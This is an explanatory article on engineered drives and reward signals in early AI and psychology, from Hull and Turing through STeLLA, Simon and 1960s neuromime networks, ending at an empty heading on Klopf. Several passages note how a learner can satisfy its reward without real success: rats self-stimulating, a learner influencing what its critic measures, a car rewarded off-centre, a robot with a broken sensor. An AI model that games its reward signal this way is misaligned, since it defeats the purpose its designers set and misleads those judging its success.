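# Engineered drives in early AI: self-esteem, satisfaction and curiosity, and their relation to later research on intrinsic motivation

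## What drives and intrinsic rewards are

An engineered drive is an internal state or signal that pushes a machine towards some kinds of behaviour, whatever its current task. Designers have mostly named these drives after human motives, such as pleasure, self-esteem, boredom and curiosity. They began building them in the late 1940s, and have put them in both symbolic programs and networks of artificial neurons. Since about 1990, researchers in a separate line of work have built learning agents that generate their own rewards for novelty, learning or competence.

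In the 1960s the American psychiatrist Kenneth Colby wrote a program that simulated a neurotic patient and stored a level of self-esteem. Around 1990 the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed an agent that received reward when its own predictions turned out wrong, which encouraged it to seek out surprises. Both machines hold a quantity that no particular task requires, and both behave differently when that quantity changes. They may have nothing else in common, since Colby was modelling a person and Schmidhuber wanted a machine to learn about its surroundings. Comparing such designs means looking beyond the names to what each machine measures and how it uses the measurement. Whether the later researchers drew on the earlier work is a separate question, because engineers can arrive at the same mechanism independently.

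### Needs and drives

The psychologist Robert Woodworth, who wrote about drives in 1918, took the word from mechanics, where it meant the supply of energy that sets a machine moving (Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci, 2019).

By the 1940s the leading account of drives was Clark Hull's, developed at Yale. It rests on the idea of a controlled variable, a quantity that a system acts to keep near a set level, as a thermostat does with temperature. Animals do this with food, water and body heat. *El refuerzo en los Principios de conducta de Clark L. Hull* (Gondra, 2006) explains that Hull saw a need as a departure from the best conditions for survival, through either deficit or excess. In his account, a need produces a drive, which strengthens all of the animal's habits at once. The need also produces a local sensation, such as hunger pangs, which directs behaviour because the animal has learned particular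 responses to it.

Hull wanted equations. Hull, in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries* (1949), wrote the strength of a learned response as a product:

E = D × V × K × J × H

Here D is the drive, V the intensity of the stimulus that triggers the response, K the effect of the amount of food, J a factor that shrinks the longer the food is delayed, and H the strength of the habit, which rises towards 1 as rewarded trials accumulate. He also plotted D against hours without food. D rises almost in a straight line for about three hours, levels off, rises again to a peak near hour 59, and then falls as the animal weakens.

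Hull's theory multiplies drive by habit strength, so an animal with no drive should do nothing, however strong its habits. But rats that had eaten their fill still responded in the experimental box. According to Gondra, Hull explained this by suggesting that other drives might still be active when hunger was not.

Drives also explain learning in this system. When a response coincides with a fall in the drive, the animal becomes more likely to repeat it. A neutral stimulus that regularly accompanies the fall also comes to reinforce responses, an effect called secondary reinforcement. But Hull was inconsistent about what has to fall, which in some passages of his 1943 book is the need and in others the sensation that accompanies it. The sensation can change well before the need does. Food takes time to digest, so a meal acts as a reward while the rat's body still lacks nourishment.

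Engineers adopted the scheme almost unchanged. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, the computer scientist Andrew Barto (2012) describes a common method for robots. The robot monitors a few important variables, such as battery level and temperature, acts when one of them crosses a threshold, and treats the drop in the drive as the reward.

### Monkeys, puzzles and novelty

In 1950 Harry Harlow and two colleagues gave rhesus monkeys a complicated mechanical puzzle to unlatch. The monkeys worked at it for many hours and learned to open it without error, though they received no food or water for doing so. Harlow's group attributed this to a "manipulation drive". Barto lists other results from the same literature that were hard to explain. Under some conditions hungry rats explored an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach new places.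 Monkeys pressed a bar to look out of a window.

Two facts count against the explanation available to Hull's theory, that exploring became a secondary reward because it had led to food in the past. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have experienced the many pairings with food that this explanation requires. Exploration also keeps its appeal without food, whereas a secondary reward loses its force unless the primary reward is occasionally presented again.

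Robert White argued in 1959 that adding separate drives for manipulation, exploration and activity would stretch the concept of a drive beyond recognition. Exploration does not arise from a bodily deficit, and it fades gradually instead of reaching a climax as eating does. A more serious problem is that an animal that seeks out novelty seems to find an *increase* in the drive rewarding, the opposite of what Hull's account predicts. White proposed instead a general motive to have effects on the world, which builds competence, his term for the ability to deal effectively with one's surroundings. He wrote that this motive fills "the spare waking time between episodes of homeostatic crisis."

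White argued that drives like hunger explain only part of motivation, but he did not dispute Hull's account of hunger itself. Psychologists did not abandon Hull's theory immediately. In *The Motivation of Behavior* (1961), Judson Brown still rated the multiplicative drive theory as probably the most useful one available. An engineer looking to psychology for a model of motivation at that time would have found both the thermostat model and criticism of it. The critics' ideas were harder to build, since Hull had supplied formulas and White had not. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (2025) reports that computational models are still largely missing from self-determination theory, the school of psychology that counts competence among the basic needs, and draws on formulas from artificial agents to help supply them.

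The psychologist Daniel Berlyne studied which properties of a thing make an animal curious about it. His candidates included novelty, complexity, and surprise (experience that contradicts an expectation). He thought that curiosity is strongest at moderate levels of these properties, because a wholly familiar object is dull and a wholly strange one is confusing or frightening.

A 1957 experiment by William Dember, Robert Earl and N. Paradise showed that the level of complexity rats prefer can rise over time. They put rats in a figure-eight runway with horizontal stripes on the walls of one loop and vertical stripes on the other. The horizontal stripes look much the same throughout to a running rat, while the vertical ones flicker past. Rats that began by preferring the plainer loop later spent most of their time in the busier one, and few moved the other way. Dember and Earl proposed that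 experience makes a stimulus simpler for the animal, so its preference shifts towards something slightly more complex. If so, interest depends on both the stimulus and what the animal has already learned, and a machine would need to keep some record of its own learning to have anything comparable.

Sheldon (1969) pointed out that many field studies, and some laboratory ones, had found animals avoiding novelty more often than approaching it. A theory in which animals prefer an intermediate level of novelty allows for both. Berlyne still regarded his theory as one about drives, and his *Conflict, Arousal, and Curiosity* (1960) ends by sketching a much modified theory of drive reduction.

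### Learning from reward signals

Most of the later research uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to act so that the sum of its future reward signals is large. At each time step, the agent registers the *state* of its environment and takes an *action*. It then receives a *reward signal*, a single number measuring how good the latest outcome was. The *critic* is the component that turns states or events into these numbers. Learning changes the agent's *policy*, the rule that links states to actions.

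What the agent tries to make large is the *return*, the total of the reward signals still to come. Usually the later ones count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

The r's are the reward signals at the next step, the one after, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose that γ is 0.9 and a cleaning robot stands at a junction. A little dust on the left gives a reward signal of 5 at the next step and nothing afterwards, so the return is 5. A corridor on the right leads to a large heap, with reward signals of 0, 0 and 10, so the return is 0.81 × 10, or 8.1. A robot that has learned these values turns right. (With γ at 0.5, the return on the right would be only 2.5, and the robot would turn left.) If the critic also gives 9 for entering a room for the first time, and such a room is straight ahead, the robot goes there for a return of 9 and leaves the dust.

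The 9 and the 10 enter the sum as the same kind of number. The learning process works the same way wherever a reward signal comes from, and Barto takes this as the starting point for the whole field. Building a curious machine then means choosing what the critic computes.

Maximising a return differs from keeping a variable at a set level, as a thermostat does. Barto compares looking for a particular web site, where the search ends once you find it, with looking for the best-tasting wine, where in principle you must try them all. A machine that controls a variable has nothing more to do when the variable is at its set level, whereas an agent that maximises has no such stopping point. Barto thinks open-ended learning depends on not having one. The two ideas are easy to combine, since a critic can give a reward whenever a controlled variable moves back towards its set level.

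### Where the critic sits

In Barto's account of reinforcement learning, the critic, which produces the reward signal, is inside the animal or robot. The usual diagram draws the critic in the environment, so readers tend to conclude that reward must come from outside. But the "agent" in the diagram is only the part of the animal or robot that learns from reward, and its environment includes the rest of the body and brain. When a dog is rewarded with a biscuit, the reward signal is its nervous system's response to the biscuit. A robot's critic can therefore use anything the robot contains, such as its memories, predictions or current policy.

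On Barto's account, all of an animal's reward signals come from within, including those for food. This answers the objection that a reinforcement learner can have only extrinsic motives. Kaplan and Oudeyer, in *Intrinsically motivated machines*, describe the rewards of curious robots as generated by the machine itself and not supplied by the experimenter, but this can't define intrinsic reward if food rewards also come from within. What triggers the signal doesn't separate intrinsic from extrinsic rewards either, because an external object usually provokes curiosity, and the reward value of water depends on thirst, which is internal.

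Barto calls a formal line between extrinsic and intrinsic rewards "elusive" and uses a continuum instead. At one end are reward signals with a direct and obvious connection to survival and reproduction, such as those from eating. At the other are signals such as those from play, whose benefits are delayed and indirect. For most purposes, he still finds it good enough to use psychologists' rough distinction between doing something for a specific outcome and doing it because it is interesting.

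Machines have no evolutionary history, so the distinction between their extrinsic and intrinsic rewards has to be based on the task. An extrinsic reward depends on an outcome somebody wants, such as points in a game. An intrinsic reward is one that the critic computes from the agent's own experience, learning or ability. More technically, *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, treats extrinsic reward as a fixed function of the environment. The cleaning robot fits this well, since the large heap is worth 10 on both the first day and the hundredth, while a new room is rewarded only once. Battery level is harder to classify. It is internal to the machine, but the owner wants the battery charged, and Kaplan and Oudeyer class hunger, its animal counterpart, as extrinsic. A reward that depends on an internal state is therefore not necessarily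 intrinsic.

A drive need not produce a reward signal, and how it works depends on the kind of machine. A symbolic program works on explicit statements, rules and goals, so its designer can add a variable named "self-esteem" and write a rule that uses it. Anyone can then read the variable's value at any time. In a network of artificial neurons, which some engineers of the 1960s called neuromimes, behaviour depends on the strengths of many connections, so a drive has to act by changing the activity of the units or the connections between them. In either kind of machine, the name "self-esteem" is little evidence that the drive resembles self-esteem.

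### Four questions for any drive

We can compare drives from such different machines by asking four questions. What does the machine measure? What signal does it compute from the measurement? Does that signal steer its current choice or change its future behavior? How can the machine satisfy the drive without achieving the success the drive stands for?

For hunger in Hull's rats, the measurable quantity is hours without food, and the signal is the drive, D. On the curve Hull plotted, D rises at first but declines after 59 hours, even though the need keeps growing.

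Hunger both steers behaviour and affects learning, so the two roles are easy to confuse. Barto describes a 1971 experiment in which S. O. Mollenauer trained rats to run down an alley for food. Rats that were hungry in both training and the test ran faster than rats that were hungry in neither. Rats that trained hungry but ate before the test slowed down at once, without first having to learn that food was now less rewarding. The drive acted directly on their behaviour. A standard reward signal changes behaviour only by first altering the policy.

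Many learning programs use surprise, the difference between a predicted result and the observed one, to correct their predictions. Barto warns against mistaking this for curiosity. Surprise becomes a motive only when the program also chooses its actions to encounter more or less of it.

Animals provide the clearest example of satisfying a drive without achieving the success it normally promotes. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats will work for electrical stimulation of certain parts of the brain. Even rats that lack nothing work for it eagerly, though it neither feeds them nor helps them reproduce. Barto places the critic outside the learning component, which gives a machine some protection against this problem because the learner cannot simply set its own reward. However, the learner can still influence whatever the critic measures.

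## Pleasure and satisfaction as signals of success in early learning machines

In a 1948 report called "Intelligent Machinery", the British mathematician Alan Turing described several "unorganised" machines, which start with little structure and acquire it through training. One of them, the P-type, had two inputs that a teacher could use to train it. Turing called one pleasure or reward, and the other pain or punishment.

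### Turing's pleasure and pain

A P-type machine works from a table that lists the situations it can be in and the action it takes in each. Most of the actions are blank at first. When the machine reaches a situation with a blank entry, it picks an action at random, writes it into the table as a tentative entry and carries it out. A pleasure stimulus makes all the tentative entries permanent, while a pain stimulus cancels them.

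Suppose the machine is a small vehicle and its teacher wants it to find a charger. In situation 1, turning left leads to situation 2 and turning right leads to situation 3. In situation 2, turning left hits a wall and turning right reaches the charger. In situation 3, turning left reaches the charger and turning right leads to situation 4, where turning left also reaches the charger. The teacher gives pain for hitting the wall and pleasure for reaching the charger. The table below shows two attempts, with a question mark for each tentative entry.

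| Situation | At the start | Hits the wall | After pain | Reaches the charger | After pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blank | left? | blank | right? | right |
| 2 | blank | left? | blank | blank | blank |
| 3 | blank | blank | blank | right? | right |
| 4 | blank | blank | blank | left? | left |

On the first attempt the vehicle goes left twice and hits the wall, so the teacher's pain stimulus cancels both entries. On the second attempt it goes right, right and left, reaching the charger, and pleasure fixes all three entries. From then on it follows this route without random choices.

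Both stimuli had the wrong effect on some steps. Pain cancelled the first left turn, although it began a good two-step route. Pleasure fixed the right turn in situation 3, which was a detour. Later pain can't remove that detour, because pain cancels only tentative entries.

The machine in this example does not measure its own success. The teacher watches and decides whether it has succeeded, and the stimulus changes only what the machine will do later. Pleasure here is a reward signal but hardly a drive, because it has no level that rises or falls and nothing in the table makes the vehicle look for more of it. Once every entry is permanent, further pleasure has no effect.

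Turing tested his machines with pencil and paper. Rouly recounts in *Artificial Intelligence Using P-Type Unorganised Machines* that Turing wanted training methods closer to the education of a child, but found the work "altogether too laborious" and hoped electronic computers would make it practical. By Rouly's account, more than fifty years passed before anyone reported a working electronic version.

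### Dividing the credit

The detour in the vehicle's table is a small example of a problem that Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, described in 1961. He was discussing machines that learn from a trainer, who rewards behaviour after it happens. The trainer only has to recognise success or improvement, not know how to solve the machine's problem.

Minsky's simplest model is gentler than Turing's table. Suppose an animal turns right with probability p, and the trainer wants it to turn right. Each time it does so, the trainer's reward changes the probability to

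p′ = θp + (1 − θ)

where θ is a number between 0 and 1. If the trainer dislikes what happened, the new probability is θp instead. With θ at 0.9 and p at 0.5, one reward raises the probability to 0.55 and one negative signal lowers it to 0.45. A smaller θ makes learning faster, while a θ close to 1 smooths out accidents because each single result counts for less.

The formula works well when a single choice immediately produces a result, but a game of chess involves many choices and gives only one result, at the end. Minsky asked what a trainer should do when a million decisions have led to a success. Giving each decision a millionth of the credit makes sense only if the decisions are nearly independent, which they are not in hard problems.

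One discouraging example was R. M. Friedberg's program, which learned to write other programs for a simple simulated computer. It generated 64 instructions at random and ran them on a task such as combining two stored bits. When they succeeded, each instruction became a little more likely to appear in the same place again. The program learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times as long as pure chance would have.

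Friedberg and his colleagues then modified the generator and the reinforcement, and gave the program some useful instructions to start from. This improved its performance to slightly worse than chance. They concluded that reinforcement could still be a basis for a learning machine, because versions with it generally did better than versions without it. Minsky disagreed. He thought the changes had mainly made the search more random, which moved the results closer to chance. He also thought it was a mistake to reward instructions one by one, because an instruction is useful only as part of a group that works together.

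His main remedy was to supply rewards along the way. One way to do this borrows secondary reinforcement from psychology. Minsky gave the learning machine a device that records which signals from the environment tend to come before the trainer's rewards. When one of these signals appears, the device issues a reward. If the device's rewards can in turn make earlier signals rewarding, the machine can build a chain of rewarding signals and work through a long problem with no trainer present.

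Minsky saw a danger in this because the device's output feeds back into what it learns from, so it can end up rewarding signals that are no longer related to success. He remarked that chains of this kind are very hard to demonstrate in lower animals, and suspected this was because such a loop is hard to keep stable.

Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which Minsky admired, got a signal from every move without waiting for the game to end. The program scored a position, then looked several moves ahead and scored it again based on what it found. It used the difference between the two scores to correct its scoring method. Minsky also recommended training a machine on a graded series of problems, each solvable with methods learned from the one before.

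### STeLLA

In 1961 the engineer John Andreae began work on a learning machine at the Standard Telecommunication Laboratories in Harlow, Essex, and named it STeLLA after the laboratories. He called its success signal "reward", which was by then the usual word. "Pleasure" remained in use, as in "Experiments with a Pleasure-Seeking Automaton", which J. E. Doran of Edinburgh published in 1968.

Andreae and Gaines (1966), in *An Introductory Description of the STeLLA Learning Machine*, explain the machine's task by describing a person who faces a row of lights, each on or off. Below the lights is a row of buttons, which the person may press one at a time, and below the buttons is a single reward light. The person has to make the reward light flash as often as possible and knows nothing else about the situation. The pattern of lights can represent whatever a designer wants the machine to sense,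 and the buttons can represent whatever it can do.

STeLLA begins by pressing buttons at random. When the reward light comes on, it stores the last pattern of lights and the last button pressed, and marks the pair as leading to reward. If that pattern appears again, STeLLA presses the same button. It also stores the pair that came just before, marked as leading to the first pair. In this way it builds paths backwards from the reward, one step at a time.

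*A Learning Machine in the Context of the General Control Problem* (Gaines and Andreae, 1966) describes a simulated driving task that makes the difference from Turing's machine clear. STeLLA had to steer a car along the centre of a straight road 40 feet wide, at a constant 30 miles an hour. Every fifth of a second it received a ten-digit pattern giving the car's position and angle, and it could steer left, right or straight. The road sloped to the sides, and the car skidded at random about once in fifty intervals. The reward signal came on whenever the car was within 5 feet of the centre and within 11 degrees of straight.

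On one early run, STeLLA steered at random, hit the kerb, bounced back and reached the reward region at the twelfth recorded position. It then stored only the last step, a left turn. Turing's pleasure stimulus would also have made permanent the earlier choice to steer straight, which had sent the car into the kerb.

A stored path can still loop, so STeLLA needs to measure how close it is to reward. It keeps a weight for each connection between one pair and the next, and treats these weights as probabilities. Suppose pair B leads straight to reward with a weight of 0.5, and pair A leads to B with a weight of 0.8. The expectation of reward is then 0.5 at B and 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, at A. Moving from A to B raises the expectation, so STeLLA counts the step as a success and strengthens the connection. Moving from B back to A lowers the expectation, so it counts as a failure even if it happens reliably.

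This is close to Minsky's secondary reinforcement. A rise in expectation serves as a reward at steps where the reward light does not flash. The machine computes that rise from its own memory, but the whole calculation still depends on earlier flashes.

Because storage was expensive, the designers used a single weight to represent both how often a step occurs and how often it brings the machine closer to reward. STeLLA therefore cannot distinguish a step that always happens but seldom helps from a rare one that always helps.

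Success also affects which situations STeLLA treats as alike. Each digit of a stored pattern has its own weight. When the current pattern differs from the stored one, STeLLA adds up the weights of the digits that differ, and if the total is below a threshold, it acts as though the two patterns were the same. If the action succeeds, those weights fall, which makes STeLLA more likely to ignore the same differences in future, and if it fails, they rise. After enough trials, a light that has no bearing on reward has little effect on whether STeLLA treats two patterns as the same.

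STeLLA's predictor learns without any reward. It estimates which pattern will follow if the machine presses a given button in a given situation, and Andreae and Gaines excluded the reward light from this task. When STeLLA is in a situation that no stored path covers, it uses the predictor to look ahead for a way onto one. If the predictions become too unreliable before they reach a path, the machine returns to random search.

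Gaines and Andreae reported that random steering took an average of 8 seconds, or 40 actions, to reach the reward region. They illustrated what the machine had learned with a run from about the 768th position onwards. The predictor helped with one decision, and stored pairs supplied the rest until the car was travelling in the reward region. The run shows that the method can work on a noisy task, but they gave no average for the trained machine to compare with the 40 actions. P. H. Hammond, who reviewed the session's papers for the congress, said that there was still no way to compare such a machine quantitatively with ordinary controllers. He added that an engineer with a real road would simply install guides along it.

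The driving results came from computers, although Andreae's colleague Peter Joyce built much of a mechanical tortoise. The relays that served as its brain took up so much room that they stood apart from it and were connected by radio. In *1962-6 – "STeLLA" Cybernetic Tortoise*, a page on the robot-history website Cyberneticzoo, Andreae recalls that the Post Office relays proved too unreliable. He and Gaines had given a different reason in 1966, writing that a finished machine could "do no more than remind us of what we had once thought interesting".

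Andreae later explained that STeLLA could not keep similar sequences apart because it chose each action from the current pattern alone. If it had learned "two times two equals four" and then "three times two equals six", it could not tell which number should come after "equals". Driving down a straight road did not expose this weakness, since the car's present position and angle were enough to steer by. Andreae eventually replaced STeLLA with PURR-PUSS, which took account of more of the recent past and sought novelty as well as reward.

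### Who decided what counted as success

At the London congress, Gaines said he expected engineers to buy learning machines as sealed components with inputs, outputs and a reward channel. An engineer would connect one to a factory process, for example, and send a signal through the reward channel whenever the process reached a desired state. Gaines's experiments at Cambridge, with both people and simulated machines, supported Minsky's advice about graded training. Some tasks that learners could not master directly became quick to learn after a series of easier versions.

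In this arrangement the experimenters alone define success. STeLLA's experimenters wrote what Andreae called "world programs", which determined how the lights, including the reward light, responded to the buttons. In the driving task they chose the limits of 5 feet and 11 degrees. The task was to drive down the centre of the road, but a car that kept 4 feet to one side would have earned just as much reward.

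W. K. Taylor, another speaker in the discussion, thought it mattered little whether the teacher was inside or outside the learning system. He called any independent source of information that selectively changes the system a teacher. On his account, an animal that learns by trial and error has an "internal teacher" that classifies the patterns it receives as good or bad. Evolution has eliminated the animals whose teachers got this wrong. The learning rule can stay the same wherever the teacher is, but a designer who moves the teacher inside has to specify in advance what it will respond to, whereas a human trainer can notice a bad habit and stop rewarding it.

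In work from 2000, Rouly changed Turing's machine by defining pleasure as the reduction of a drive, following Hull. He gave the drives to a simulated mouse in an enclosure with a feeding station in each corner. Only one station worked at a time, and the mouse could follow the smell of food. It chose its actions from a prepared library of behaviour. When a sequence of actions ended in feeding, the fall in hunger made that sequence permanent, while pain erased sequences.

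Rouly ran 255 mice without the learning mechanism and 255 with it. The first group could smell food and move towards it, but none survived. Most of the learning mice also died. Their mean lifetime was 2,870 steps, with a standard deviation of 1,819, though three lived for about 20,000 steps, until Rouly ran out of time and had to stop them. He argued that their performance was far beyond chance. That is plausible given how the first group fared, but three successes in 255 is a low success rate for a training method.

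When Rouly examined the three survivors' tables, he found that they had learned to stay near the food and not to explore. This suits a machine whose only pleasure is a reduction in a drive, because a mouse that has eaten gains nothing by walking around. The training signals now came from inside the mouse instead of from an outside teacher, but Rouly had still decided what behavior they would teach. In later simulations from 2007, he gave each animal four P-type machines, one for each of four needs taken from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy.

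### Satisfaction as a reason to stop

Herbert Simon, a psychologist and economist who had helped write some of the first problem-solving programs, was interested in how a program can determine when to stop pursuing a goal. *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (Simon, 1967) replied to the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had complained that computer programs lacked emotion and served a single motive, while human thinking serves many at once. Simon agreed that existing programs had these limits and set out to show that programs could be built without them.

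Simon assumed that people and programs do roughly one thing at a time, working through a hierarchy of goals. Each goal consists of smaller ones, just as walking to an address consists of walking blocks and crossing streets. Such a program must detect when a smaller goal is finished so that it can return to the larger one. Simon gave four conditions for deciding that a smaller goal is finished.

- *Aspiration achievement*: the program has reached the goal, for instance by finding a proof.
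- *Satisficing*: it has done well enough, for instance by finding a chess move that wins at least a pawn.
- *Impatience*: it has used up its time, and may take the best option found so far.
- *Discouragement*: it has tried a set of methods and all of them have failed.

A chess program that looks for a move winning at least a pawn stops when it finds one. If the first move it examines gains nothing and the second wins a pawn, it plays the second, even if a third would have won a rook. The search need not change the program's later behaviour, so given the same position again, it could examine the same moves in the same order. In Turing's machine and in STeLLA, by contrast, success changes what the machine will do next time. STeLLA also continues after a success, since its task is to make the light flash as often as possible.

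In Simon's scheme, a goal can therefore end without success. Impatience and discouragement stop work on a goal just as a proof does, and a low standard lets the program finish early with a poor result. Simon needed these ways of stopping because other goals might be waiting. Hunger or thirst could add a goal to the queue, and the program would turn to it when the current one ended. He noted that this works only if meeting the needs takes a small part of the available time and the needs are signaled early enough. When a need becomes urgent, its drive passes a threshold and interrupts the current activity.

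Simon also doubted that learning requires reward. He drew on experiments on latent learning, in which animals appear to learn about parts of their surroundings unrelated to their current goal. He thought learning requires knowledge of results, which a punishment often supplies as well as a reward does. In his view, motives affect learning indirectly, by determining what the animal attends to. He predicted that latent learning would occur mainly when no pressing need was competing for attention.

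On this question, STeLLA falls between Hull, who held that a fall in the drive strengthened a habit, and Simon. Its path memory keeps only what has led towards reward, while its predictor learns from whatever follows each button press, whether or not the result was good.

Simon's programs could check whether they had succeeded without a teacher or an external reward signal. A chess program, for example, could test whether a move won a pawn, although a programmer had decided beforehand that winning a pawn would count as success.

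## Goals and emotions in early networks of artificial neurons

Simon's programs stored their goals as explicit statements. A network of artificial neurons has only the activity of its units and the strengths of their connections, so its designer has to express a goal as a signal. In the 1960s the US Air Force paid for work on such networks through its bionics programme, which looked to biology for engineering ideas. Lieutenant Colonel Jack Steele, at the Aerospace Medical Research Laboratories in Ohio, oversaw contracts with two companies, both of which started work in 1964. The companies studied artificial neurons called neuromimes, and hoped that many copies of a simple unit could produce some of the flexibility of a brain.

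### The neuromime

Steele had developed a neuromime himself, and Colour (1966), in *Information Handling Properties of Neuromime Nets*, worked out its mathematics at Systems Research Laboratories in Dayton. Colour arranges neuromimes in groups, or levels. Each neuromime has 40 input lines. Twenty carry signals from other levels or from the outside world, and twenty carry the outputs of neuromimes on the same level. In each set of twenty, half the lines excite the neuromime and half inhibit it. Every line has a weight, and the neuromime multiplies each signal by its weight before adding up the results:

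I = B + M₁ × (weighted exciting signals − weighted inhibiting signals, from outside the level)

S = M₂ × (weighted exciting signals − weighted inhibiting signals, from within the level)

R = max(I + S, 0)

R is the output. It can't fall below zero, so a neuromime with more inhibition than excitation stays silent. B, M₁ and M₂ are controls that apply to the whole level.

After producing an output, the neuromime changes its weights. For an exciting line from outside the level, the rule is

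change in weight = F × R × (signal on this line − average signal on the exciting lines)

Inhibiting lines follow the same rule with a minus sign. For example, a neuromime might have only three lines, all exciting, with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, no bias and M₁ at 1. Signals of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 give an output of 0.27 + 0.2 + 0.03, or 0.5. The average signal is also 0.5. With F at 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.02, the second doesn't change and the third falls by 0.02. The same signals would now give an output of 0.516.

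One line can gain weight only if another loses it, because the differences from the average always add up to zero. Colour also capped every weight. If one pattern recurred often enough, the strongest exciting lines would all reach the cap and the others would drop to zero. He expected this to happen rarely, since patterns vary. Usually some neuromime already responds strongly to a new pattern, and it adapts to that pattern more than the others do. Because different neuromimes respond to different patterns, the level gradually divides the patterns among them without a teacher.

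Each control applies to a whole level. When the bias B is low, the level responds only to the patterns that best suit its weights, and raising B makes it respond to patterns it used to ignore. The ratio of M₂ to M₁ sets how much neuromimes on the same level influence one another. F sets how fast the weights change but doesn't affect the current output. The signals for all these controls can come from anywhere in the system. In one simulator, the program adjusted the bias automatically to keep a level's activity within a set range. The bias then works rather like a drive, since it makes the whole level more or less responsive whatever the task.

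The rule for changing weights contains no term for success, so a neuromime strengthens a harmful response as readily as a helpful one. Colour listed "how we should reinforce the network" among his unsolved problems, and hoped that Frank Rosenblatt's theorems about the perceptron, an earlier trainable network, would help. F might provide a way to reinforce the network, because a negative F reverses the change in the weights. A critic could make F positive after a success and negative after a failure, but this would not solve Minsky's problem of dividing the credit among many units.

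### A value system for competing goals

Colour's list of unsolved problems also contains a sketch of what he called a value system, a hierarchy of goals for a machine to pursue. A goal-seeking unit handles each goal. It receives a list of sensor readings, I, and holds a list of desired readings, G. It subtracts one from the other and turns the difference into commands:

D = I − G

C = −TD

The transformation T converts differences in the readings into commands for motors or other devices. The minus sign makes the commands counteract the difference, as in a thermostat. The readings can describe the machine itself as well as its surroundings, so a goal might concern its battery.

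Several units may send contradictory commands to the same motor. To settle such conflicts, Colour gave the primary goal one unit of value, which it divides among its subgoals, and they divide theirs further down. A subgoal that serves several higher goals adds up the values it receives from them. Each unit keeps back some value, V, for its own commands, unless it leaves all action to its subgoals. The priority of a command is then

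U = V × C × W

where W is a weight that stops the priorities of a unit's commands from adding up to more than its value.

A hypothetical small robot with four goals illustrates the arithmetic. Its primary goal is to keep working, but only the subgoals produce actions. The battery goal and the collision goal both depend on a sharp camera image, so some of the value of each goes to a fourth goal, keeping the image sharp.

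| Goal | Value received | Value passed on | Value kept for commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep working | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Keep the battery charged | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Avoid collisions | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Keep the camera image sharp | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

Suppose that T and W are both 1, and that the wheels can carry out only one command at a time. The battery reading is 0.5 and its goal is 0.9, so D is −0.4 and C is 0.4, a command to drive towards the charger. The priority of this command is 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.12. The camera's blur reading is 0.2 and its goal is 0, which produces a command to slow down. The priority of that command, ignoring its minus sign, is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. The bumper registers no pressure, so the collision goal produces no command. The robot drives towards the charger because that command has the highest priority.

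Then it hits a chair and the bumper reading jumps to 0.8. The collision goal now sends a command to back away with a priority of 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.40, which overrides the others. Colour dealt with emergencies this way. An emergency goal can hold a large value all the time without overriding other goals, because the priority of its commands is usually close to zero. Simon's scheme, by contrast, needed a separate interrupt for urgent needs.

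The wheels in the example obey the command with the highest priority. Colour let each device have its own rule, so a device that distributes power could do so in proportion to need and value. Value determines which command a device carries out now but, unlike a reward signal, leaves T and the weights unchanged, so a robot that hits the chair today will hit it again tomorrow. The scheme also depends entirely on the sensors. If the bumper breaks and always reads 0, the collision goal counts as being in its desired state, and the robot can keep pushing against the wall.

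### Looking for new inputs

Colour called a machine organised this way a "bug", because its designer would program all its behaviour in advance. Neuromimes can adapt, so he suggested what an adaptive version might do. A unit could construct its own T, and the system could redistribute value to improve its behaviour. Two units that kept obstructing each other could create a new unit to regulate them both. The system might also add or delete goals.

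He also proposed that a unit should seek new inputs if it cannot distinguish between signals that it needs to treat differently. Suppose the robot's camera shows a charger and a radiator as the same white box. Meeting the battery goal requires different commands for the two, but identical readings can only produce identical commands. The unit would have to find another reading that differs between them, such as temperature.

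This resembles curiosity because the machine looks for information when it can't make a distinction. But it searches only when a goal requires that distinction, and it stops once the unit can make it. Colour wanted the unit to discard inputs it doesn't need, whereas Harlow's monkeys kept working at a puzzle that brought them no food. "Seeking new inputs" may also mean only connecting the unit to another signal line already in the machine, which would require no exploring.

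Colour offered two possible mechanisms for all these abilities. One was homeostasis, the tendency of a system to return to equilibrium after a disturbance. The other was a form of evolution, in which the system changes its parameters at random and keeps only the changes that improve its performance. The evolutionary method needs a measure of performance, so the designer would again have to decide what counts as success.

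### Neurons that minimise their inputs

At the other company, Goodyear Aerospace in Akron, engineers gave each artificial neuron a goal of its own. Griffith, Bolen and Wuerthele, in *Further Studies on Distributed Adaptation in Neuromime Networks*, describe transistor circuits that adjusted their weights to minimise the quantity

P = R₀² + R₁² + … + Rₙ²

where R₀ is the rate of the neuron's output pulses and the other terms are the rates of its input pulses. An output adds to P, so it lowers the total only if it reduces the inputs by enough.

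For example, a neuron might control a heater and receive pulses from a cold sensor. With the heater off, the sensor sends 5 pulses a second and P is 25. If each output pulse removes one input pulse, an output of 2.5 pulses a second cuts the input to 2.5 and P to 12.5, its lowest possible value. More heating would raise P, because the extra output would add more to P than the drop in input would remove. This is close to drive reduction in Hull's account, but the neuron also limits its own output.

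A neuron can find the minimum only by testing how its output changes its inputs. The scheme worked fairly well in simple networks with simple tasks, where the weights took on the right signs, but it soon showed defects in more complicated ones. Griffith and colleagues identified two causes. A neuron could not determine whether its own activity or that of other neurons had changed its inputs, and the network did not account for the long-term effects of its actions.

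Griffith and colleagues then turned to optimal control, which minimises a penalty added up over the whole future. The method uses extra variables to summarise how the present state will affect later penalties, and each unit adjusts itself using its share of the calculation. They compared these variables to acquired drives, because in both cases a present signal stands for something in the future. Their tests succeeded on systems up to second order, such as a moving object whose position and speed both matter. Hardware problems stopped a fifth-order test before it was complete.

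### Klopf's hedonistic neuron

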